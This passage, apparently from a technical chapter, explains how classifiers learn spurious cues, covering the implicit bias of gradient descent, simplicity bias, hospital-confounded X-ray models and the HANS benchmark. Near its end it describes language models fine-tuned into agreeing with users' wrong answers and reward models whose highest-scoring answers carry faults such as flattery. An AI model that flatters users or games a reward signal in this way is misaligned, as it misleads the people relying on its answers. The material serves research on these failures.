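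Let $v(x)$ be how well an input $x$ really fits the intended concept, and let $e(x)$ be the classifier's error, so that its score is

$$s(x)=v(x)+e(x).$$

The error may be small on almost all ordinary inputs. But a search picks the $x$ with the largest sum, which can be an input with a low $v$ and a very large $e$. The more inputs the search can reach, the more likely it is to find such an input.

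Rowley and colleagues' preferred detector, with its one false detection in 3.6 million windows, gives an idea of the numbers. If $f$ is this error rate and the windows are independent, the probability of finding at least one false detection among $N$ windows without a face is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

The probability reaches one half after about 2.5 million windows, roughly as many as in ten small photographs, and 99 per cent after about 17 million. These figures are for a blind search through ordinary scenery. A search that adjusts the pixels to raise the score, as people do when they build adversarial examples, would normally need far fewer attempts.

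This distinction underlies a dispute about the AI Impacts comparison. One objection was that the "faciest" possible image from a network would not look much like a human face. Defenders of the comparison replied that this misunderstands how the portraits are made. The network that draws them is a generator, which turns random numbers into images that resemble its training photographs. Setting all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a normal face.

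Both descriptions can be correct, because they refer to different operations. The generator's central image is a typical face. The "faciest" image is the one a classifier scores highest, and searching for it has often produced distorted patterns that no one would mistake for a photograph. The objectors argue that the second operation is the relevant one for a machine that acts, because such a machine searches for the outcome that scores best, whether or not it is typical.

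The defenders answer that a machine could instead combine a model of plausible plans with a classifier that favours good ones, much as image generators combine a model of realistic pictures with a description of the desired picture. The search would then stay close to familiar cases, where the classifier is reliable. The objectors accept that this helps with faces, since a good picture of a face is also a typical one. They doubt that it would help as much with plans, because some of the best plans may be unlike anything people have tried, and such a search would not find them.

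## Why training settles on one cue rather than another

When several concepts fit a training set, which one a network learns depends on how reliably each cue goes with the label, how easily the network can extract the cue, and how many counterexamples the training set contains. Counting the concepts that fit doesn't tell us which one the network will learn.

### When a spurious cue improves the predictions

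Some classifiers rely on a spurious cue because it improves their predictions. Suppose many training faces are blurred, so the best face-based cue classifies 90 per cent of windows correctly, while the indoor setting classifies 85 per cent correctly, and the two cues make their mistakes independently. When the cues agree, they are right 98 per cent of the time, but when they disagree, the face-based cue is right only 61 per cent of the time. A classifier that ignores the setting can't distinguish these cases, so it will be too cautious when the cues agree and too confident when they disagree. Using the setting lowers its loss, both in training and on held-out data from the same source.

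*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for linear regression. It measures reliance on a background by replacing the object in front of it and checking how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. Some reliance on the background can lower the test loss, provided the test data contain the same correlation as the training data.

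In such cases the problem is in the data, and even an ideal learning method would use the spurious cue. But that can't be the explanation when the intended cue is always right. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a person's hair is enough to tell whether they are blond, but classifiers trained on it also use the person's sex, because few of the blond people in it are men.

### The cost of using each cue

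A small calculation shows how a classifier can rely more on a spurious cue than on a perfect one. It uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Labels are 1 and −1, and an example's margin is the classifier's output multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means the answer is right. Training chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

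The examples have these features:

- The intended cue has size 0.1. Its value is 0.1 when the label is 1 and −0.1 when the label is −1, without exception.
- The spurious cue has size 1. Its value equals the label, except on $m$ counterexamples, where it has the opposite sign.
- Each example also has a private noise feature of size 1, which is zero in every other example. A speck of dust on a single photograph would be such a feature.

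A classifier that uses only the intended cue needs a weight of 10 on it, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. The penalty for that weight is 10² = 100, however many examples there are.

Alternatively, a weight of 1 on the spurious cue gives every ordinary example a margin of 1, at a cost of 1. The same weight gives each counterexample a margin of −1, so its private feature has to contribute 2. That takes a weight of size 2, which costs 4. The classifier has then memorised the counterexample, and the total cost is

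$$1+4m.$$

This is below 100 as long as $m$ is at most 24, so although both rules fit the training set perfectly, the spurious one has the lower penalty until there are 25 counterexamples. If the intended cue were half as large, using it alone would carry a penalty of 400, and the spurious rule would have the lower penalty for up to 99 counterexamples.

The true optimum mixes the two. Let the spurious cue contribute a share $s$ of the margin on ordinary examples and the intended cue the remaining $1-s$. The cost is then

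$$100(1-s)^2+s^2+4ms^2,$$

which is smallest at $s=100/(101+4m)$. (This ignores small private weights on the ordinary examples, which make little difference in a set of 1,000.) A new counterexample has a private feature that the classifier has never seen, so its margin depends only on the two cues and equals $1-2s$.

| Counterexamples in training | Cost, intended cue only | Cost, spurious cue and memorising | Cost of the best mixture | Margin on a new counterexample |
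|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 100 | 41 | 29.1 | −0.42 |
| 24 | 100 | 97 | 49.2 | −0.015 |
| 25 | 100 | 101 | 50.2 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 100 | 201 | 66.8 | 0.34 |

The mixture misclassifies new counterexamples up to $m=24$, the same point at which the simpler comparison reverses. Trained on the invented set of 1,000 windows, which includes 50 counterexamples, it would classify new counterexamples correctly but still give the indoor setting about a third of the margin.

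### Why gradient descent tends to small weights

The calculation assumes a preference for small weights, although the usual loss has no term for it. The preference comes from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights described earlier, when a linear classifier can separate the two categories.

The usual loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once the classifier labels every example correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up all the weights, so they grow without limit. The label the classifier gives depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to each other.

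Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction approaches that of the smallest-norm solution, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a margin of at least 1. This happens because each example's influence on the next step is roughly proportional to $e^{-\text{margin}}$. An example with a margin of 10 has about seven times the influence of one with a margin of 12. Once the weights are ten times as large, the margins are 100 and 120, and the ratio is about 485 million. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins therefore determine almost all of the adjustment. The direction settles where the smallest margin is as large as possible for weights with a given sum of squares, which is the direction of the smallest-norm solution.

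The weights approach their final direction very slowly. After $t$ steps the loss is of order $1/t$, but the distance from the final direction is generally of order $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

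The theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks because they aren't linear. *Position* (2026) notes that later work extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In that later work, margins grew after the training error reached zero in small networks trained on standard image datasets. Many practical networks aren't exactly homogeneous, and few train long enough to approach the limit, so the worked example is a guide to the direction of the bias rather than a prediction.

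### Shortcuts despite a perfect intended cue

The result depends on the private features. Without them, a classifier could not memorise a counterexample, so a single one would force the smallest-norm solution to ignore the spurious cue entirely. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study only tasks in which the intended cue is perfect and the spurious cue has two values, and ask why classifiers still fail.

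One cause is what they call a geometric skew. In features computed from handwritten digits, the researchers observe that the weights needed to separate the categories grow with the number of examples. They don't explain why, but larger sets may contain rarer and harder examples. Because of this growth, separating only the few counterexamples takes much smaller weights than separating everything. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the spurious cue for the majority and the other features for the counterexamples, as in the worked example.

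Let $r$ be the norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) needed to separate the counterexamples without the spurious cue, divided by the norm needed to separate all examples without it. If the spurious cue has size 1, its weight $w$ in the smallest-norm solution satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

With $r=0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue on an example with a margin of 1 then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which makes the answer wrong. As counterexamples become as common as ordinary examples, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

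The other cause, a statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its cue goes with the label. If a spurious cue of size 1 matches the label on 90 per cent of examples, its weight changes in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the intended cue in the worked example, the corresponding figure is only 0.1. Because that cue is also a tenth the size of the spurious one, it contributes 80 times less to the output after one step. Later steps can correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls.

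To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of pictures and added a spurious cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Duplicates add no new information and don't change the smallest-norm solution, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the spurious cue. This happened with both a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet, a common kind of convolutional network, on small photographs.

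A spurious cue can be hard to recognise by eye. In a further experiment, researchers tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no correlation between tint and animal. A ResNet trained on these photographs lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test pictures were green. The researchers attribute the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would see in the pictures.

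In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a classifier can memorise its training examples even when it has fewer weights than examples. Their linear classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples. The intended cue, of size 1, always matched the label. The spurious cue, of size 10, matched it 90 per cent of the time in training, and the other 298 features were noise. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier classified every training example correctly. On test data in which the spurious cue matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 per cent, worse than guessing.

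The classifier got about 90 per cent of ordinary test examples right, but only about 30 per cent of new counterexamples. It had fitted the counterexamples in training by using combinations of the noise features, which were useless on new ones. The theorem behind the experiment requires the spurious cue to be large enough, the counterexamples to be fewer than a tenth of the examples, and the noise features to be numerous enough in relation to them.

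### Larger networks and rare groups

If a network can keep relying on a spurious cue by memorising the counterexamples, a larger network may rely on the cue more, because it can memorise more easily. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this for recognising blond hair in CelebA, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of the same design at different widths, the widest 96 times as wide as the narrowest, and gave rare groups such as blond men more weight in the loss, so that every combination of hair colour and sex counted equally.

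The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 74.4 per cent. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly and had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40 per cent. A different kind of model showed the same pattern on bird photographs.

A simulation with 3,000 examples helps explain the result. When 10 per cent of the examples were counterexamples, the best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5 per cent and the largest models about 45 per cent. When half were counterexamples, so that the spurious cue was no longer correlated with the label, the largest models did best. Greater size therefore lowered worst-group accuracy when the spurious cue was less noisy than the intended one and had few exceptions, but not by itself.

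The argument for this resembles the worked example, except that the intended cue is noisy. A classifier using the noisy cue must memorise a fixed share of all the examples, whereas one using the spurious cue need only memorise the counterexamples. If counterexamples are rare enough, the spurious rule has the smaller norm. The theorem applies only if there are at least 100 counterexamples and they make up at most one in 2,001 examples, so the training set must contain at least 200,100 examples. The simulation suggests that the effect also occurs well outside those conditions.

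Giving the rare groups more weight didn't prevent this in the large models, because once a model fits every example, the weighting doesn't change the smallest-norm solution. Without the weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. Sagawa and colleagues used networks that are small by present standards and varied only their width. Their results don't show that today's larger models, which also train on far more varied data, rely more on spurious cues.

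### Simple cues

The worked example gives each cue a size, but cues also differ in how complicated a rule they require. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this complexity by counting the straight cuts the rule needs. If a feature is above zero in every positive example and below zero in every negative one, a single cut separates them. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands along the feature, the rule needs four cuts, so the feature counts as more complex.

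When simple and complex features both predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest one. Shuffling the complex features among the examples had no effect on the networks' answers, while shuffling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. This was true even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks did learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

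The same happened with pictures. Each image in one category had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four well-known convolutional networks of the time learned to read the digit and ignored the vehicle. One of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

In the most surprising experiment, a simple feature was right only 95 per cent of the time, while complex features were always right. The networks again relied on the simple feature alone, and scored between 94 and 95 per cent on new data. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. An extensive search over training settings didn't help. Here the preference for a simple cue lowered accuracy even without distribution shift, so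 an ordinary held-out test would show the loss, though not its cause.

These datasets are artificial, and they pair extremely simple cues with much harder ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic data because it had no general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but this result is still far from covering the deep networks people use.

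Simplicity bias can also do harm without a spurious cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform unequally on two groups, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for it to learn. The same effect may be relevant to the face detectors that did worst on Black faces even though other groups were about as scarce, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

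### How easily a network can extract a cue

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a cue that earlier experiments often mixed. Predictivity is how often the cue gives the right label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The researchers varied availability mainly by amplifying one cue relative to the other.

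They generated 3,200 training examples in which the intended cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the spurious cue was equally or less predictive. They tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of cue values and calculated how closely its answers followed each cue. They then subtracted the same measure for the statistically best classifier, because some use of the spurious cue was justified. They call the difference, which is the network's excess reliance on the spurious cue, shortcut bias.

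When two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more available one, and if that cue was amplified enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. In one series of experiments, the spurious cue was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as strong as the intended one, and adding layers to the network increased the bias toward the spurious cue. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased than linear ones.

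A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives a simple rule for when this happens. Let $a$ be a cue's amplification and $\mu$ its average distance from zero, in standard deviations, so that a larger $\mu$ means a more predictive cue. A network with the common ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product

$$a\mu.$$

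$\mu$ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. Training therefore favours the less predictive cue if it is more than 1.24 times as strong as the other. A cue that is right only 60 per cent of the time would have to be about five times as strong as the 90 per cent cue. The rule predicts the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size. Under the paper's approximations, the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it could be very small for modest changes in a cue's strength.

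In pictures, a cue can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture, with the colour of each serving as a cue. A ResNet relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. This plausibly explains why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. Tightly cropped windows, like those used by Rowley and colleagues' detector, contain less background, but a pattern such as two dark spots can still be easier to extract than a whole face.

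### Texture, shape and network design

The best-known bias of image classifiers is towards texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested it with pictures in which the two cues conflict. They used a style-transfer program to give a cat in a photograph the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified the picture as "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat. In experiments, people strongly favoured shape.

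The same network learned to use shape when it trained on a version of ImageNet altered by style transfer, which makes texture an unreliable guide to the category. Its design didn't prevent it from using shape. In the original photographs, texture and shape nearly always agree, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it used. These measurements describe convolutional networks from 2018. Current vision models have different designs and training data, and may not prefer texture to the same degree.

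Some design differences do exclude a cue altogether. In the experiment with stars and moons, a fully connected network learned location, which a convolutional one could not have learned. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, compared three designs on cues they had planted, some based on position and others on brightness. They trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and combines information from all of them, then tested each with and without the cues.

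Convolutional networks trained in small steps were the least likely to rely entirely on the planted cues. Vision transformers made almost no use of the real content of the pictures when a planted cue was present, especially if they lacked positional encodings, the signals that mark each patch's position in the picture. This fits the idea of availability fairly well, because a transformer without those signals can't easily use the arrangement of an object's parts but can still use brightness. The ranking may not hold for other cues, or for transformers already trained on a large and varied collection of pictures.

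Shah and colleagues found much less variation between designs. On their artificial data, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the same simple feature. The cues in that data differed so much that the network's design probably had little effect.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

When no cue is much easier to learn than the others, the choice may depend on accidents of training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term "underspecification" for the resulting problem, that a training procedure can return many classifiers that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

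Rowley's two face detectors are a small example, since their overall scores were similar but most of their false detections differed. The overall scores gave little reason to choose one detector over the other, although the choice could matter a great deal on a particular photograph.

The worked example has a similar tipping point. Suppose 2.5 per cent of examples are counterexamples, and someone draws several training sets of 1,000. Each set will contain 25 counterexamples, give or take five. Some of the classifiers will get new counterexamples right and others will get them wrong, but their held-out scores will differ by only about 2.5 percentage points. If each set had only two or three counterexamples, every classifier would make the same mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it.

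### Data, loss or architecture

Researchers disagree about which part of this process is the main cause. In the worked example, the number of counterexamples comes from the data, the preference for small weights comes from the loss and gradient descent, and the sizes of the cues depend partly on how the network processes its input. Changing any of these can change which cue the network learns.

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the wrong cue to the loss, which rewards ever larger margins. They argue that this is a mistake when the intended cue predicts the label perfectly, because a classifier using that cue alone can give every example the same margin. They prove that, in their linear task with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all examples must ignore the spurious cue. On CelebA, penalising large margins without changing the data or the network raised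 worst-group accuracy from 72.8 per cent to between 79.4 and 82.8 per cent, depending on the form of the penalty. The comparison used only two runs, and the result for the ordinary loss varied considerably between them.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks with more weights than examples, as the researchers acknowledge. In the worked example, the rule that uses the spurious cue and memorises the counterexamples also gives every training example a margin of 1. Requiring equal margins therefore doesn't exclude this rule, so any benefit of equal margins in large networks must also depend on something else, such as how training arrives at one of the many rules that have them.

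Hermann and colleagues attribute more of the problem to architecture, and conclude that a tendency towards shortcuts is a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear networks. They found linear models nearly unbiased, which seems to contradict the result of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier did worse than guessing. The difference probably lies in the data. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, the two categories overlap and there are no separate noise features, so a linear classifier can't memorise the exceptions. Its best weights are then finite, and making a cue ten times as strong makes its weight ten times smaller, which leaves the answers unchanged. When the classifier can fit every example, the preference for small weights determines which solution training reaches, and a stronger cue has an advantage even in a linear model.

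Researchers also disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues point out that a network using all the features in their data would have a much larger margin, meaning the distance from an example to the nearest input with a different label. Their networks instead relied on the simple feature and had a small margin, which seems to count against any theory based on large margins. Puli and colleagues reply that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive cue later. The two groups are partly measuring different things. In a linear model, small weights and a large distance in the input are equivalent, but in a deep network a rule with small weights can lie close to the examples.

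A shared measure would make such disputes easier to settle. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and argues that any definition has to compare one feature with another. Worst-group accuracy, the effect of scrambling a feature, and how much more a network relies on a feature than the best classifier does are all reasonable measures, but they may rank the same networks differently.

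Training settings complicate the comparisons further. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that changing only the size of the training steps and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 percentage points, which is more than they gained by changing the loss. Comparing losses or architectures under the same settings may therefore measure how well those settings suit each one. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude from their results that no single mechanism explains these failures even in the simplest tasks, and the later experiments have given little reason to expect one in deep networks.

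## The same failure in medical, text and lie-detecting classifiers

Many experiments on inductive bias use cues that researchers planted, such as a digit above a photograph of a truck. Classifiers have also learned wrong cues that nobody planted, from datasets assembled to solve a practical problem.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018). They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

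The researchers measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. One likely reason is that it could recognise the hospital. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that radiology staff place in a corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the tokens weren't necessary, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify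 the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

A short calculation shows how much the hospital alone is worth. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of all other images that come from there. Take a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and breaks ties at random. Its AUC is

$$a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}.$$

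In the two collections, $a$ is about 0.915 and $b$ about 0.201, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images. A rule that ignores the lungs therefore scores higher than the trained network did in Indiana.

The cue is useless within a single hospital, where the same network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its score in Indiana was no lower than these, and was higher than those of networks trained on only one of the hospitals (0.725 and 0.756). So the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 shows that the first score was inflated, rather than that the network became worse at recognising pneumonia outside its home hospitals. With the threshold set to find at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the images without pneumonia in the combined test set, but 77 per cent of them in Indiana.

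A further experiment gives better evidence that the hospital cue does harm. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 per cent of each set had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The "Hospital alone" column in the table is calculated with the formula above, and the last two columns give the AUC of the trained networks.

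| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the label, the network did better on those two hospitals and worse in Indiana. The pattern is clear, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the individual scores there are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. It also fits the harm that Compton and colleagues later measured from pooling hospital data.

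The dataset violates the assumption that positives and negatives come from the same sources. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling standard was also looser at Mount Sinai than at the other two sites, because the software that labelled its images counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore reflect labelling rather than illness.

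Training and using a classifier at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent in the ward images and 32.8 per cent in the emergency images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

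### COVID-19 from two separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset to find out what such networks learn. It had 408 positive images, which others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

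No positive image comes from the NIH and no negative image comes from the web, so two cells of the four-cell table are empty. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore separates the categories perfectly. The network did very well on held-out images from this dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues report that it lost half its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

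The researchers checked whether something other than a spurious cue could explain the drop in performance. Simpler networks did no better on the Spanish images, so network size was probably not the cause. The label might also have meant something different in the Spanish data. Images chosen for publication tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and so included infected patients whose lungs may have looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

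They then altered individual images to test particular cues. X-rays carry a marker for the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. Giving a negative image the marker from a positive one raised the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered it. Both swaps had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimate, although neither this change nor the marker swap affects the lungs.

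The images also contained signs of disease that the network could have used. When the researchers trained a program to make COVID-negative images look positive, it changed the markers and the image borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does. The network could therefore have learned either kind of cue, and nothing in the dataset favored the lungs.

Drawing both categories from one region didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained more networks on the Valencia images, using 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from the wider regional hospital system. These networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from the other dataset.

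Even a good score on outside data wouldn't have shown that the network relied on real signs of COVID-19, because some spurious cues are present in both datasets. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both. If men made up more of the positives in both, a network that used sex as a cue would keep part of its advantage. The researchers reasonably infer that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they didn't measure how much of the half that remained on outside data depended on cues like sex.

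*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable X-ray and scan classifiers. The paper names shortcut learning as one major reason and adds that more data doesn't necessarily help. For example, more images from the same two sources would leave the same two cells empty.

### Sentences that share their words

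In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In 2019, the standard training set was MNLI, with 392,702 sentence pairs. After fine-tuning, BERT, one of the best language models of the time, labelled 84.1 per cent of MNLI's test pairs correctly.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that such classifiers had learned a much simpler rule, answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It wrongly gives the same answer when the second is "The judge paid the actor".

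MNLI contains few examples that would teach a classifier to avoid this rule. Where the rule applies, it is right for 2,158 pairs and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89 per cent. A narrower version, which answers "yes" if the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, is right for 1,274 pairs and wrong for 72. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can learn to answer "no" to such pairs and keep the word rule for everything else, which leaves only 128 counterexamples in the whole training set.

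McCoy and colleagues tested for the rule with HANS, a collection of 30,000 sentence pairs they generated in which the second sentence used only words from the first. The correct answer was "yes" for half the pairs and "no" for the rest. They trained BERT and three older models on MNLI, then tested them on HANS. All four models answered "yes" almost every time, so they were nearly always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50 per cent. BERT answered "yes" to every pair like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", although the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

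People can answer most of the questions correctly. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent, and 95 online workers averaged 76 per cent. The workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", so the word rule doesn't seem to explain their mistakes.

MNLI contains every combination of label and cue, but one is so rare that it barely affects training. McCoy and colleagues blame the data more than the networks. Earlier research had shown that BERT handles subject–verb agreement well, so it probably had the information to tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI had not taught it that this information matters for inference. The network's design also had some effect. One of the older models, which received each sentence already divided into its grammatical parts, did noticeably better than the other two on some kinds of sentence pair, despite training on the same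 examples.

The researchers also added 30,000 new pairs, built in the same way as HANS, to the training set. BERT and most of the others then did very well on HANS. But BERT could pick up a new wrong cue when the researchers left out some kinds of pair. When they left out true passive pairs, such as the one about the actor paying the judge, BERT got none of those pairs right in the test. The added examples still included many false passive pairs, so BERT probably learned that a passive first sentence always means "no".

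All four models are far smaller than current language models, so their scores on HANS don't show what today's systems can do. The results are of more lasting interest for showing how a model can fit a rare counterexample by adding a second simple rule.

### Restaurant reviews and ambiance

A more recent experiment used a training set with no counterexamples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) study the effects of training a language model to give similar answers to related questions or across repeated attempts. They needed models with known faults, and made one group by fine-tuning on restaurant reviews.

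The task was to grade the sentiment of a review from 0 to 4. The researchers kept positive reviews only if they mentioned the restaurant's ambiance, and negative reviews only if they didn't. This left 4,038 reviews, half of which they used to create the faulty models. "The review is positive" and "the review mentions ambiance" fit these equally well. The test set was 4,279 reviews for which only one of the two was true.

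On average, the models' answers followed the ambiance pattern for 40.3 per cent of the counterexamples. A model that judged sentiment perfectly would score close to zero, and one that relied only on the word would score close to 100. The models may therefore have relied on ambiance a good deal but not completely, since a language model has usually read enough text before fine-tuning to tell praise from complaint, which makes the intended cue easy to extract.

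But the paper gives no score for models fine-tuned on unfiltered reviews, so the 40.3 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If the top two grades count as positive and the bottom two as negative, a model that picked grades at random would also match the pattern 40 per cent of the time. Some of the 40.3 per cent could therefore be ordinary inaccuracy.

Consistency training made no systematic difference. Across models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the share of answers that followed the ambiance pattern fell in about half the runs (86 of 173). This isn't surprising, because a classifier that always treats "ambiance" as praise is already perfectly consistent.

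### Agreeing with the user

Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on an even smaller set of about 20 examples on greatest common divisors, in which a user proposes an answer and the model confirms it. The user is always right, so "check the calculation" and "agree with the user" both fit every example. Only examples with a wrong answer could distinguish the two rules.

When users in the test proposed wrong answers, the models agreed with them 77.6 per cent of the time on average. The figure varied widely between models, and the researchers excluded runs in which fine-tuning had not produced the fault. Still, twenty correct examples were enough to teach many models an unintended rule.

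The same ambiguity can affect a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers where people have marked the one they prefer, then use its scores to choose or reinforce answers. The intended cue is quality, but if people generally prefer the longer answer, or the one that agrees with them, then length or agreement will also predict their choices.

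Choosing the answer with the highest score is a search, like the one for the "faciest" image, so a wrong cue matters more here than in an ordinary classifier. Suppose a program generates $k$ answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ has some fault, such as flattery. Africa and Mani show that the probability of a fault in the chosen answer is

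$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big],$$

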